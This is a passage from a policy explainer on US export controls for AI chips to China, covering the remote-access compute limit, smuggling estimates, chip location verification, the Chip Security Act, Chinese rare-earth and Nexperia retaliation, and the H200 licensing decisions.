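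BIS also claims that part of this was already illegal. It says the 2023 phrase "for an entity" always covered data centres where a Chinese company had remote use of more than half of the computing power. It has told companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls such claims "contestable", and they are hard to reconcile with the advice BIS gave in 2009 and 2014.

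The legal basis for the new restrictions is uncertain too. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed the extra power. WilmerHale doubts whether current law authorises every part of the rule. BIS's best argument is probably that the rule formally controls chips and servers, which BIS clearly has authority over, and uses the customer's identity only to decide when that hardware needs a licence.

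### How much computing power is allowed?

The limit is 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP". Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

A data centre can therefore provide Chinese companies with up to 757 H100s without exceeding the limit. The table also gives National Law Review's figures for newer chips.

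| Hardware | Approximate TPP | Number needed to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB300 rack (72 chips) | 3,888,000 | 4 racks |

The Diffusion Rule would have let a single customer import more than twice as much each year, 26,900,000 TPP, without a licence.

A cluster of this size could still train a capable model. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.788 million hours of chip time on Nvidia's H800. The H800 is a version of the H100 made for China, with the same speed at this kind of arithmetic but slower connections between chips. The same number of hours spread across 758 H100s would take about five months, or 3,680 hours per chip. DeepSeek's total excludes the chip time used for its earlier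 research and experiments.

The same training run would take longer on 223 B300s, probably seven or eight months. The B300 gets its high TPP from 4-bit operations, while DeepSeek did most of the work with 8-bit ones. Two clusters with the same TPP can therefore train the same model at different speeds.

V3 is now far behind the leading models, and the largest data centres contain hundreds of thousands of chips. A Chinese company that relied on one cluster below the limit could not compete at the frontier, but it could adapt an existing model, test new training methods or serve a modest number of users.

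### Reactions in Malaysia

The Malaysian bank CIMB says Malaysia has the most to lose of the Southeast Asian countries. Data centres and cloud computing made up RM123.5 billion, or 35.2%, of the investment the country approved in the first nine months of 2026. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* reports CIMB's worst case, in which a six-month disruption to data centres and the postponement of a quarter of the capacity under construction would lower economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points. That is a small loss for an economy that grew by 5.5% in the third quarter of 2026.

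The government quickly decided to cooperate. Johari asked Washington to clarify the rule but told operators to follow it. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions* quotes him as saying, "Whoever is willing to comply, comply, then you can buy the chip." After the Megaspeed listing, the government instructed operators not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them services.

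Johari has also argued that the United States should do more itself to check buyers and tell Malaysia which companies plan to bring in chips. Malaysia does not make the chips and had no record of who rented them, but it can require every operator in the country to report, which BIS cannot do directly.

Investors have been more worried than ministers. Samuel Tan, a property consultant, told Mustaffa that projects in Johor that depend heavily on Chinese customers could struggle to get funding. The former project manager who estimated Chinese demand said up to half of the signed future capacity in Southeast Asia "may not happen". Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, thinks the risk is smaller because Western companies run most of the largest data centres and mainly use the capacity themselves.

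Amir probably has the better argument about existing sites, while the investors probably have the better argument about planned ones. Large American cloud companies can still import chips under the exemption and find other customers to use their data centres. A new local operator that expected Chinese clients now needs one licence for its chips and another to serve those clients above the limit. It also has to find a lender willing to wait for both licences.

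### Ways round the rule

The simplest way round the rule may be to rent from several unconnected operators. The limit applies to each data centre or linked group, so a Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten independent operators if none of them had other Chinese customers. It would struggle to train a single large model this way, because the chips in a training run must exchange data constantly. If it connected the sites closely enough for such training, BIS might count them as linked. But it could use each cluster for a separate task, such as running experiments, generating training data or answering users' questions.

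An operator can also be unaware of who its customer really is. A Chinese company could rent through a local business with local directors, or pay a foreign firm for a finished model. The rule covers both arrangements, but the operator would have to discover them. The presumption against sellers should help, because an operator that refuses to answer questions could lose its supply of new chips. It helps less when the customer gives false answers or the operator already has all the chips it wants.

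Small clusters are also hard to find. At about 1,000 watts per chip, a cluster at the limit of 758 H100s would use less than one megawatt. Malaysia's 117 data centres have a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts, an average of about 200 each. The cluster would therefore add less than 1% to an average site's maximum demand, too little to stand out in the power figures that Malaysia plans to collect. The digital ministry does not expect to present its data-centre bill to parliament until 2027, so compulsory reporting may begin after the February deadline for existing services.

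The extra enforcement staff that BIS has requested would help, but the Megaspeed case suggests that staffing is not the only constraint. BIS listed the company 17 months after Nvidia had decided to stop selling to it. BIS had added no one to the Entity List since October 2025, and Reuters reported in June 2026 that the administration had decided against listing more than 100 companies, partly to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. Political caution can delay a listing however many investigators BIS has. The administration was also divided over the remote-access rule. BIS's own announcement described the rule as written by, and at the direction of, the Treasury and the National Security Council.

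The rule does not cover data centres in the United States. National Law Review explains that chips installed there have never been exported, so the rule does not apply to a Chinese company that rents them, even if it exceeds the limit. The US government has more power over these sites than over any in Malaysia, but it would need another legal basis to use that power. The Remote Access Security Act was partly meant to provide one.

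Chinese companies could also rent chips that the United States does not control. Huawei is the obvious supplier, but it makes few chips. A foreign operator that also wants Nvidia chips would take a serious risk by installing Huawei's, because BIS has warned against using them. Huawei's chips are therefore unlikely to replace much of the rented capacity soon.

Smuggling may be a more immediate alternative. While Chinese companies could rent advanced chips in Malaysia, apparently legally, they had less reason to pay smugglers to bring the same chips into China. If the new rule works, the incentive to smuggle will grow.

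## How many chips are diverted, and can a chip be tied to a location?

In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips (quoted in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*). On 3 December 2026 he told a US Senate committee that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, and he blamed a supply chain too complicated to track, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Nvidia and its critics still disagree about the scale of the diversion.

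### Estimates of diverted chips

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. Its 2025 report, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, models two kinds of smuggling operation. In one, shell companies buy small batches from resellers outside China and send them on. In the other, a working cloud company buys large volumes from server makers and passes some of them on. The researchers gave each unknown, such as the number of front companies, a range of plausible values, then ran the model repeatedly with randomly drawn values to get a spread of totals.

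They also found 132 advertisements for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claims about their stock implied that they had about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS considers these data patchy and probably unreliable.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates how many chips were smuggled up to the end of 2025. It counts in H100-equivalents, so a chip more powerful than an H100 counts as more than one. It combines two estimates. The first adds up the chips in indictments and press investigations, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China by the volume each one sells. Journalists can find these dealers because reselling the chips is legal in China. The first estimate has a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents, and the second has a median of 700,000.

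| Estimate | Period | Median | 90% range | Share of China's AI computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand (rounded) | 10% of capacity acquired for training, 6% for running models |
| ChinaTalk | To end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000–1.3 million | About 16% |
| Epoch AI | To end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million | About a third |

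Estimates of the diverted share use different totals. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's total computing power at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including what Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's median estimate of diverted chips would be about 24% of that total. Its range is about a fifth to more than half when measured against only the chips inside China. CNAS's ranges are also wide, at 1–40% for training and 1–30% for running models.

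The ranges are wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. The allegations on Epoch AI's list add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. The total would be 375,000 if investigators and journalists had found 80% of all diverted chips, and 3 million if they had found only 10%. Epoch AI considers both rates possible and uses a median of 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

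The known total is uncertain because nearly nine-tenths of it comes from two unproven cases, one involving employees of the American server maker Supermicro and the other involving the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI treats the difference of 50,000 as possibly diverted, but its model allows for the possibility that none reached China. Huang told the Senate that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, although Megaspeed had blocked some inspections.

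In October 2026 Nvidia called the chip diversion that authorities and the press had found "a drop in the ocean" compared with China's existing capacity, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). By Epoch AI's figures, the known alleged diversion amounts to about a quarter of the computing power that China had bought legally or made itself by the end of 2025. Without the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases, it would be less than 3%. Nvidia's description is plausible only if both cases are largely unfounded.

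The three estimates are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure for 2024 and Epoch AI borrowed CNAS's method for estimating dealers' sales. Customs data provide a separate check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. A gap this large makes it harder to believe that smuggling is negligible, although trade figures can also differ for innocent reasons.

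Epoch AI's median estimate of the computing power smuggled to China would be about 3% of the world's AI total. Chinese companies are known to own just over 5%, so the smuggled chips would bring their share to roughly 8%. Smuggling on this scale would greatly help China's AI developers but still leave them far behind their American competitors.

### Prosecutions and enforcement

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people over the Supermicro servers, including the company's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw. They allegedly sent servers to China through Taiwan and Southeast Asia in 2024 and 2025, using false documents and dummy equipment to pass audits, according to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*. The servers were worth $2.5 billion, but the indictment explicitly alleges only that $510 million worth reached China. BIS had put a hold on shipments to the buyer long before the charges became public,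 but any penalty depends on the courts.

The Hao Global case is much smaller but rests on firmer evidence. According to a plea deal cited by Epoch AI, 1,776 H100s probably reached China. That is less than 1% of the known total.

The largest recent penalties fell on established companies. Cadence pleaded guilty in July 2025, admitted 61 violations and paid $140 million. Miller & Chevalier note that Cadence exported to an organisation related to its Chinese military customer after its own lawyers had spotted the warning signs and started to drop that customer. Applied Materials settled for $252.5 million three and a half years after its last unlicensed shipment to SMIC.

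Fines like these do little to deter a shell company, which can disappear once it has sent the chips on. The profits are also large. In one case on Epoch AI's list, servers that cost about $50 million sold for $103 million.

CNAS estimated that smugglers made about $140 million from three reported deals, while BIS had $55 million a year to enforce all its export controls. BIS's whole budget was $191 million in 2025. Congress added $44 million for enforcement in 2026, which would bring the total to about $235 million if the rest stayed the same. The White House had requested $313 million. BIS has begun to use the extra money to hire agents and overseas officers. The increase it wants for 2027 would also pay for specialised engineers.

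### How location verification works

Location verification lets a chip's owner or a regulator check roughly where the chip is after its sale. The most widely discussed method measures how long the chip takes to answer a message. It uses a secret digital key that many recent AI chips already contain for proving their identity.

1. A trusted "landmark" server, at a known location, sends the chip a new random number and starts a timer.
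2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The server stops the timer and checks the signature. A valid signature shows that the reply came from that chip's key, and the new number shows that nobody prepared the reply in advance.
4. The server uses the delay to calculate the greatest distance the chip could be from it.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal can have spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way:

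200 km × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

The chip must therefore be within 1,000 km of the server. It is probably much closer, because cables rarely run straight and the chip needs time to sign its reply. A slow reply leaves the chip's location open, because someone could have delayed it to make the chip look farther away. They could not make the signal travel faster than light, so a fast reply shows that the chip is nearby.

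For example, if a server in Kuala Lumpur received a chip's reply within 10 milliseconds, that could rule out China as the chip's location, because China is well over 1,000 km away. The same reply time would prove little for a server in Hanoi, which is less than 200 km from the Chinese border. The Hanoi server would need a reply within about one millisecond, which would put the chip within 100 km. Checks from several servers can narrow the area further.

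A successful location check does not show who is using the chip or what it is computing. A Chinese company could rent it remotely without changing the result. The method also works only when the chip is switched on and connected, so the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* warns that it gives little information during shipping and storage. A chip that stops replying may be in China, in a warehouse or broken, so someone has to investigate.

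The check also depends on the key staying inside the chip. Someone who extracted the key could answer from a computer near the server while the chip ran elsewhere. Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that a realistic standard is hardware that reveals tampering, since no design can reliably withstand every attack by a government. Such hardware would still be useful against commercial smugglers, who would have to break into thousands of chips without leaving signs of it.

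### Tests and deployment

Researchers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a software-only scheme would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Two sources cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* said that Alphabet, Google's parent company, uses something similar to track its AI chips across its data centres. Alphabet controls those data centres, however, so its experience is weak evidence of how well tracking works when the owner wants to defeat it.

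Nvidia's own system, Fleet Intelligence, began as an optional service for customers who wanted to monitor the condition of their chips. The customer installs a program on each server, which sends data to Nvidia. Nvidia says the chip also signs a record of its configuration, which an Nvidia server checks daily or on request to confirm that the chip is genuine and its low-level software is unaltered. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system also uses communication delays to estimate a chip's location.

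On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that Nvidia will also keep checking customers' sites after delivery. An Nvidia reseller told Martin that it would gladly install the system if that helped its Malaysian customers get licences.

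The requirement has several gaps. Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, a small fraction of a world total equivalent to about 20 million H100s. The signed checks work on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. Epoch AI estimates that Hoppers made up about 83% of the chips smuggled in 2024. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for customers who don't comply. Nvidia could presumably refuse to sell them more chips, as it did with Megaspeed.

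### Is tracking a security risk?

China objects that tracking features could make American chips unsafe to use. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for chip tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

Some American critics share part of this concern. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law argues that a tracking requirement could create new security weaknesses, and that location methods are brittle and untested at scale. It compares the idea to the Clipper chip of the 1990s, an American plan to give the government access to encrypted phone calls through a chip that only one commercial phone ever used. The comparison is loose, because the Clipper chip was meant to expose the content of conversations, while a delay check needs only a signature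 and a time. But any program that reports to an outside server gives attackers a target, and many owners of AI chips keep their most sensitive machines off the internet.

A kill switch, which would let someone disable a chip remotely, would be a much greater risk to the owner than tracking. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill that would require tracking, argues that the bill forbids kill switches, but the wording it quotes says only that nobody may read the bill as requiring them. According to Infobae, Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, plans to go further next year by proposing that advanced processors need a licence to operate and must verify it before they connect. Foreign buyers therefore have some reason to worry that tracking could lead to remote control.

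### The Chip Security Act

Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Its purpose is to make sure that advanced AI chips stay where the United States has allowed them to go. A version from that July, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), allowed several ways of doing this:

- regular audits or inventories at the buyer's site
- regular certification by an American company, or its subsidiary, that it has kept secure control of all its chips
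- delay checks through a trusted landmark server
- other methods that the Commerce Secretary approves.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026. That month the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster says Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them, though they never put this in writing (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says*, 2026). Nvidia's own decision to require tracking makes the claim of infeasibility hard to defend.

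A more cautious amendment, published by the House Rules Committee (2026) in June, would have officials assess the available methods and their costs and recommend a set of them. The version prepared for the annual defence bill appears to be stronger. Eastland reports that it will direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Chipmakers would also have to notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

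The act is in the same defence package as the MATCH Act, so it too was not yet law on 5 December.

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the act would cost the government only $12 million between 2026 and 2031. The act's effectiveness would depend largely on which methods the Commerce Department accepts. If it accepts an inventory, a dishonest owner might satisfy the rule with false records. Even a strict rule would do little about the chips already in China, whose owners have no reason to let them respond to an American server.

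### Registries, reports and inspections

Other measures could begin without any change to the chips. CNAS proposes that BIS use its existing powers to require notice whenever someone exports a controlled chip, re-exports it or transfers its ownership. BIS could use those notices to build a registry of who owns each chip and where it should be. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* focuses on how chips get from seller to buyer, and recommends certified distributors, approved carriers and tags on shipments.

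| Measure | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Registry and resale reports | Who should have each chip, and where | Smugglers can lie or fail to report |
| Tagged shipments | The route to the buyer | Offers no protection after delivery |
| On-site inspections | What is in the building that day | Expensive, and owners can stage them |
| Video inspections | The same, at lower cost | Easier to stage or fake |
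| Delay checks | That a working chip is near a server | Show nothing in transit or storage |

CSET concluded in September 2026 that delay checks were the cheapest of the methods the Chip Security Act would allow, according to Infobae. Following up suspicious results would cost more, and BIS would need inspectors and the host government's permission to do it.

The measures work better together because each makes up for some of the others' weaknesses. The suspicions about Megaspeed's stock came from comparing imports with an inventory, which BIS could do routinely if it had a registry. Inspectors could also request a signed reply from each chip they see, which the dummy servers described in the Supermicro case could not have produced. IAPS suggests sending inspectors only where delay checks find anomalies.

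None of these methods reveals who is really behind a purchase, but employees of the buyer or the shipping company may know. CNAS therefore recommends paying whistleblowers a share of any penalty, as the US financial regulator does. The regulator's programme has paid whistleblowers more than $2.2 billion since 2011 and helped to collect at least $7 billion in penalties.

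## What can China withhold in return?

China refines most of the world's rare earths, gallium and germanium, which go into chips and data-centre equipment. It has imposed export controls on them in several steps since 2023, often soon after a new American restriction. It can also block exports from foreign-owned plants in China and refuse to buy American chips.

### Rare earths, gallium and germanium

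Rare earths are a group of 17 metals that are difficult to separate from one another. Chipmakers use some of them in polishing compounds and in sputtering targets, the pieces of material from which certain tools deposit thin films. Data centres need them for the strong magnets in hard-disk motors. According to the International Energy Agency's *New projects, partnerships and policies are needed to address supply chain risks*, China mines about 60% of the rare earths used in magnets, refines over 90% of them and makes almost 95% of the finished magnets.

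China produced 99% of the world's new gallium in 2025, according to *Gallium*, a US Geological Survey summary (Schnebele, 2026). Gallium is mostly a by-product of processing bauxite, the ore of aluminium. AI processors are silicon chips, but gallium compounds are used in lasers, telecommunications equipment, radar and some circuits in high-performance computers. China also has more than 75% of the world's germanium refining capacity, according to Business Standard (2025). Germanium speeds up some silicon transistors, and makers of optical fibre add it to the glass.

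American companies held about 3,400 kg of gallium at the end of 2025 and used about 19,000 kg a year:

3,400 ÷ 19,000 × 365 ≈ 65 days

This excludes any government stockpile. Manufacturers can replace gallium compounds with silicon in some phone amplifiers and with indium phosphide in some lasers, but they have no effective substitute for the compounds in many military circuits.

China's ban on gallium exports to the United States did less harm than these figures suggest. It began on 3 December 2024 and also covered germanium and antimony. WilmerHale's *China Imposes Series Of Measures To Counter US Export Restrictions* (2025) notes that China also prohibited, for the first time, shipments to the United States through third countries. Yet American imports of gallium metal more than doubled in 2025, to about 25,000 kg, although the ban lasted until November. Producers outside China made only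 about 9,000 kg of new gallium that year, so much of the imported metal was probably recycled, taken from stocks or shipped from China through other countries. The average price rose by about 30%, but the year's imports cost only $15 million.

Rare earths are an equally small cost for most buyers. The IEA (2026) calculates that a car would cost about 0.1% more if rare earth prices tripled. But after China began requiring licences for seven rare earths in April 2025, some carmakers cut or paused production.

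### The Affiliates Rule and China's response

On 30 September 2025 BIS published the Affiliates Rule, which extended the Entity List's restrictions to foreign companies that listed organisations own at least 50% of, directly or indirectly. BIS adds the shares of all listed owners together, so the restrictions would apply to a company owned 30% by one listed company and 20% by another.

On 9 October China's commerce ministry announced much wider controls on rare earths, batteries and superhard materials such as synthetic diamond. According to Mondaq's *PRC Announces New Export Controls On Rare Earth And Battery Materials* (2025), a ministry spokesman presented them partly as a response to the Affiliates Rule. The controls included China's own 50% ownership test.

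China also claimed authority over certain goods made abroad with its rare-earth technology, much as the United States does under its foreign direct product rule. Other listed foreign goods would need a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value. The usual US de minimis threshold for American content is 25%.

Some of the controls targeted chipmaking. Tom's Hardware's *China's new rare-earth curbs target chipmaking industry in retaliation to US restrictions* reports that exporters would need a licence to supply rare earths for making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, or memory chips with 256 layers or more. The first limit covers every leading AI processor. The IEA estimated that if China fully enforced the October rare-earth controls, $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China would be at risk. That is the value of the goods that depend on the materials,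 so actual losses would probably be smaller.

President Trump replied by threatening a 100% tariff on Chinese goods and a ban on exports of critical software, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025). He met President Xi Jinping in Busan, South Korea, in late October, and both governments then suspended their measures. Clark Hill's *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls* (2025) gives the Chinese dates:

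- **7 November:** China suspended the October controls for a year.
- **9 November:** China suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 November 2026.
- **10 November:** The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year.

China's claim over foreign-made goods was due to start on 1 December 2025 but never took effect. The licence requirements from April stayed in place.

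The Affiliates Rule was due to return on 10 November 2026, but BIS extended the suspension the day before. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) explains that the suspension now runs to 10 January 2027 and that the rule will return automatically unless BIS acts again. The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* reports that China extended its suspension of the October controls to the same date.

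On 24 November China also extended its suspension of the export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony to 27 January 2027. Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) notes that exporters still need ordinary licences and may not sell the minerals to American military users.

### Nexperia

Nexperia, a chipmaker based in Nijmegen, the Netherlands, makes simple components such as transistors, which carmakers use in large numbers. The Chinese company Wingtech bought it between 2018 and 2020. Nexperia made wafers in Hamburg and Manchester, and a plant in Dongguan, in southern China, packaged and tested many of the chips. The head of its Chinese business said about 70% of shipments came from Dongguan, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026).

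In September 2025 the Dutch government invoked the Goods Availability Act over concerns about Nexperia's management and Europe's supply of chips. It forbade the company to change its assets, business or staff for a year. In October an Amsterdam court suspended Zhang Xuezheng, Wingtech's controlling shareholder, as a director of Nexperia and placed nearly all of Wingtech's voting rights in the company under independent administration.

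China stopped exports of Nexperia's finished chips on 4 October. Carmakers soon faced shortages and delays, according to Jacobs in *Nexperia and Wingtech feud escalates, raising new fears of global chip disruptions*. The Dutch government had authority over the head office but could not make the Dongguan plant ship anything. The European factories could still make wafers, but carmakers could not use the chips until they were packaged.

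China eased its export ban in early November 2025, and the Dutch government suspended its order later that month. The court's measures remained in force, and Nexperia split in two. Evertiq's *Wingtech sues Nexperia leadership* (2026) reports that the head office stopped sending wafers to China, citing unpaid bills, while the Chinese business declared itself operationally independent. The head office accuses the Chinese managers of refusing wafer deliveries and opening unauthorised bank accounts.

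Each half has been replacing what the other used to supply. The Chinese business found local wafer makers and began early production with them in July and August 2026. It expected to make its three main product lines entirely in China by the end of the year. The head office has been increasing capacity at its plants elsewhere and expected deliveries to return gradually to normal during 2026.

The dispute continues in the courts of both countries. Wingtech sued in Dongguan in May 2026 under China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, seeking 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) and the return of its control over Nexperia. In August, Wingtech announced that the court had frozen 2.1 billion yuan of assets. Nexperia is suing Wingtech and three other defendants in Amsterdam for $2 billion, accusing them of building a competing supply chain (Li, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip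 supply chain*, 2026). Wingtech rejects the allegations (Global Times, *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit*, 2026).

In mid-November the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to withdraw its claims in China and not to enforce a Chinese court's freezing order. Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026) reports that Wingtech plans to appeal and faces penalties of up to €300 million if it disobeys. Each court can act against property in its own country, but neither can easily reunite the company.

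### The H20 and H200 chips

The Trump administration restricted sales of the H20, Nvidia's less powerful chip for the Chinese market, in April 2025 and reversed the decision within months. Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from AI chips sold in China, but Chinese officials had questioned the H20's security and discouraged companies from buying it. Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot* (2025) puts H20 sales at about $50 million in a quarter when Nvidia's total revenue was $57 billion.

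On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has roughly twice the performance of the H20, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says he checks out Nvidia memes*. BIS switched to case-by-case licensing on 13 January 2026.

*Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (Financial Express, 2026) describes two conditions on the trade. Shipments to China and Macau could not exceed 50% of the quantity sold to American customers for use in the United States. Chips bound for China also had to go through the United States for testing, which let the government collect a 25% tariff when they arrived.

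Washington approved ten Chinese buyers for Nvidia's H200 chip, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Beijing then restricted imports to encourage the use of Chinese processors. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* cites Reuters reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. The H200 has the same total processing performance (TPP) as the H100, so the chips in Hong Kong had about a fifth as much computing power as ChinaTalk estimates China has in total.

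Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, about 2% of its revenue. The figure covers all Hopper chips, and Nvidia did not say how much came from the H200. On 17 November Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping these products to China, but gave no reason. An analyst quoted in CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* thought Nvidia wanted to reassure American regulators, who were scrutinising its business in China. Beijing's import restrictions may also have made further shipments pointless.

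### What did the two governments trade?

The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule and China suspended its October controls within days of each other, and both governments later extended their suspensions to the same date. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) describes this exchange as a term of the trade truce.

Commentators also believe there was a wider bargain. A Bloomberg report in The Business Times, *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026), describes a "tacit understanding" that Washington would hold off on new technology restrictions while China kept exporting critical minerals. The table separates public decisions and statements from interpretations of them.

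| Subject | Public record | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliates Rule and October controls | Matching suspensions, extended to 10 January 2027 | Each side expects the other to restore its measure if the truce fails |
| H200 licences | Trump said he had informed Xi; BIS said sales would strengthen American technology | A concession to China, or a result of Nvidia's lobbying |
| Other chip restrictions | The United States delayed some and issued others | A tacit promise not to add new ones |
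| End of Nvidia's shipments | Kress confirmed it without explanation | American scrutiny, Chinese import limits or both |

The H200 decision is weak evidence that China used its minerals to get better chips. BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) does not mention minerals, and Beijing kept most of the chips out after Washington approved them. China may still have valued the policy change, or wanted the option of importing more later.

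### The AI Overwatch Act

The AI Overwatch Act would reduce the executive's freedom to approve sales like those of the H200. The version introduced in the House would require the Commerce Department to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain licences, and Congress could block a licence by enacting a joint resolution. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that a House committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026.

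The procedure resembles the one for major arms sales, according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026). A president can veto a joint resolution, so opponents would usually need a two-thirds majority in both chambers to stop a sale. The notice period would still make a secret or sudden deal harder.

Eastland reports that the bill's later version also aims to directly ban sales to China of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. The H200 is one generation older, so the case-by-case policy for it would apparently remain.

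David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, endorsed the criticism that the bill would limit Trump's authority. Nvidia and AMD also lobbied against the bill, arguing that broad restrictions could speed up China's development of its own chips (Asianet Newsable, *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*). But the White House added its own provisions on Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

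The Blackwell ban would take away little that Trump currently plans to offer. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that he opposes selling those chips to China now but suggested in November 2026 that he might allow it in two or three years. An 18-month ban starting in January 2027 would end in mid-2028, before he might allow sales. The bill containing the ban was in the same defence package as the MATCH Act and was not law on 5 December.

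### Does the threat of retaliation deter new controls?

American restraint during the truce suggests that China's leverage deters US export controls. BIS has suspended the Affiliates Rule twice, and the administration held back Entity List additions it had considered. Trump also reportedly delayed tougher chip limits before meeting Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* quotes him saying he did not want to "insult China just before you get there".

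But the United States announced its rule on rented computing power on 16 November, and the rule took effect three days later, on the day the two presidents met. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. Beijing could have restored its ban on gallium and germanium by letting the suspension lapse on 27 November, but it extended the suspension.

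Fear of escalation restrains China as well as the United States. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist quoted in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, thinks new rare-earth controls would destroy the truce, while China's priority is to prevent further American restrictions.

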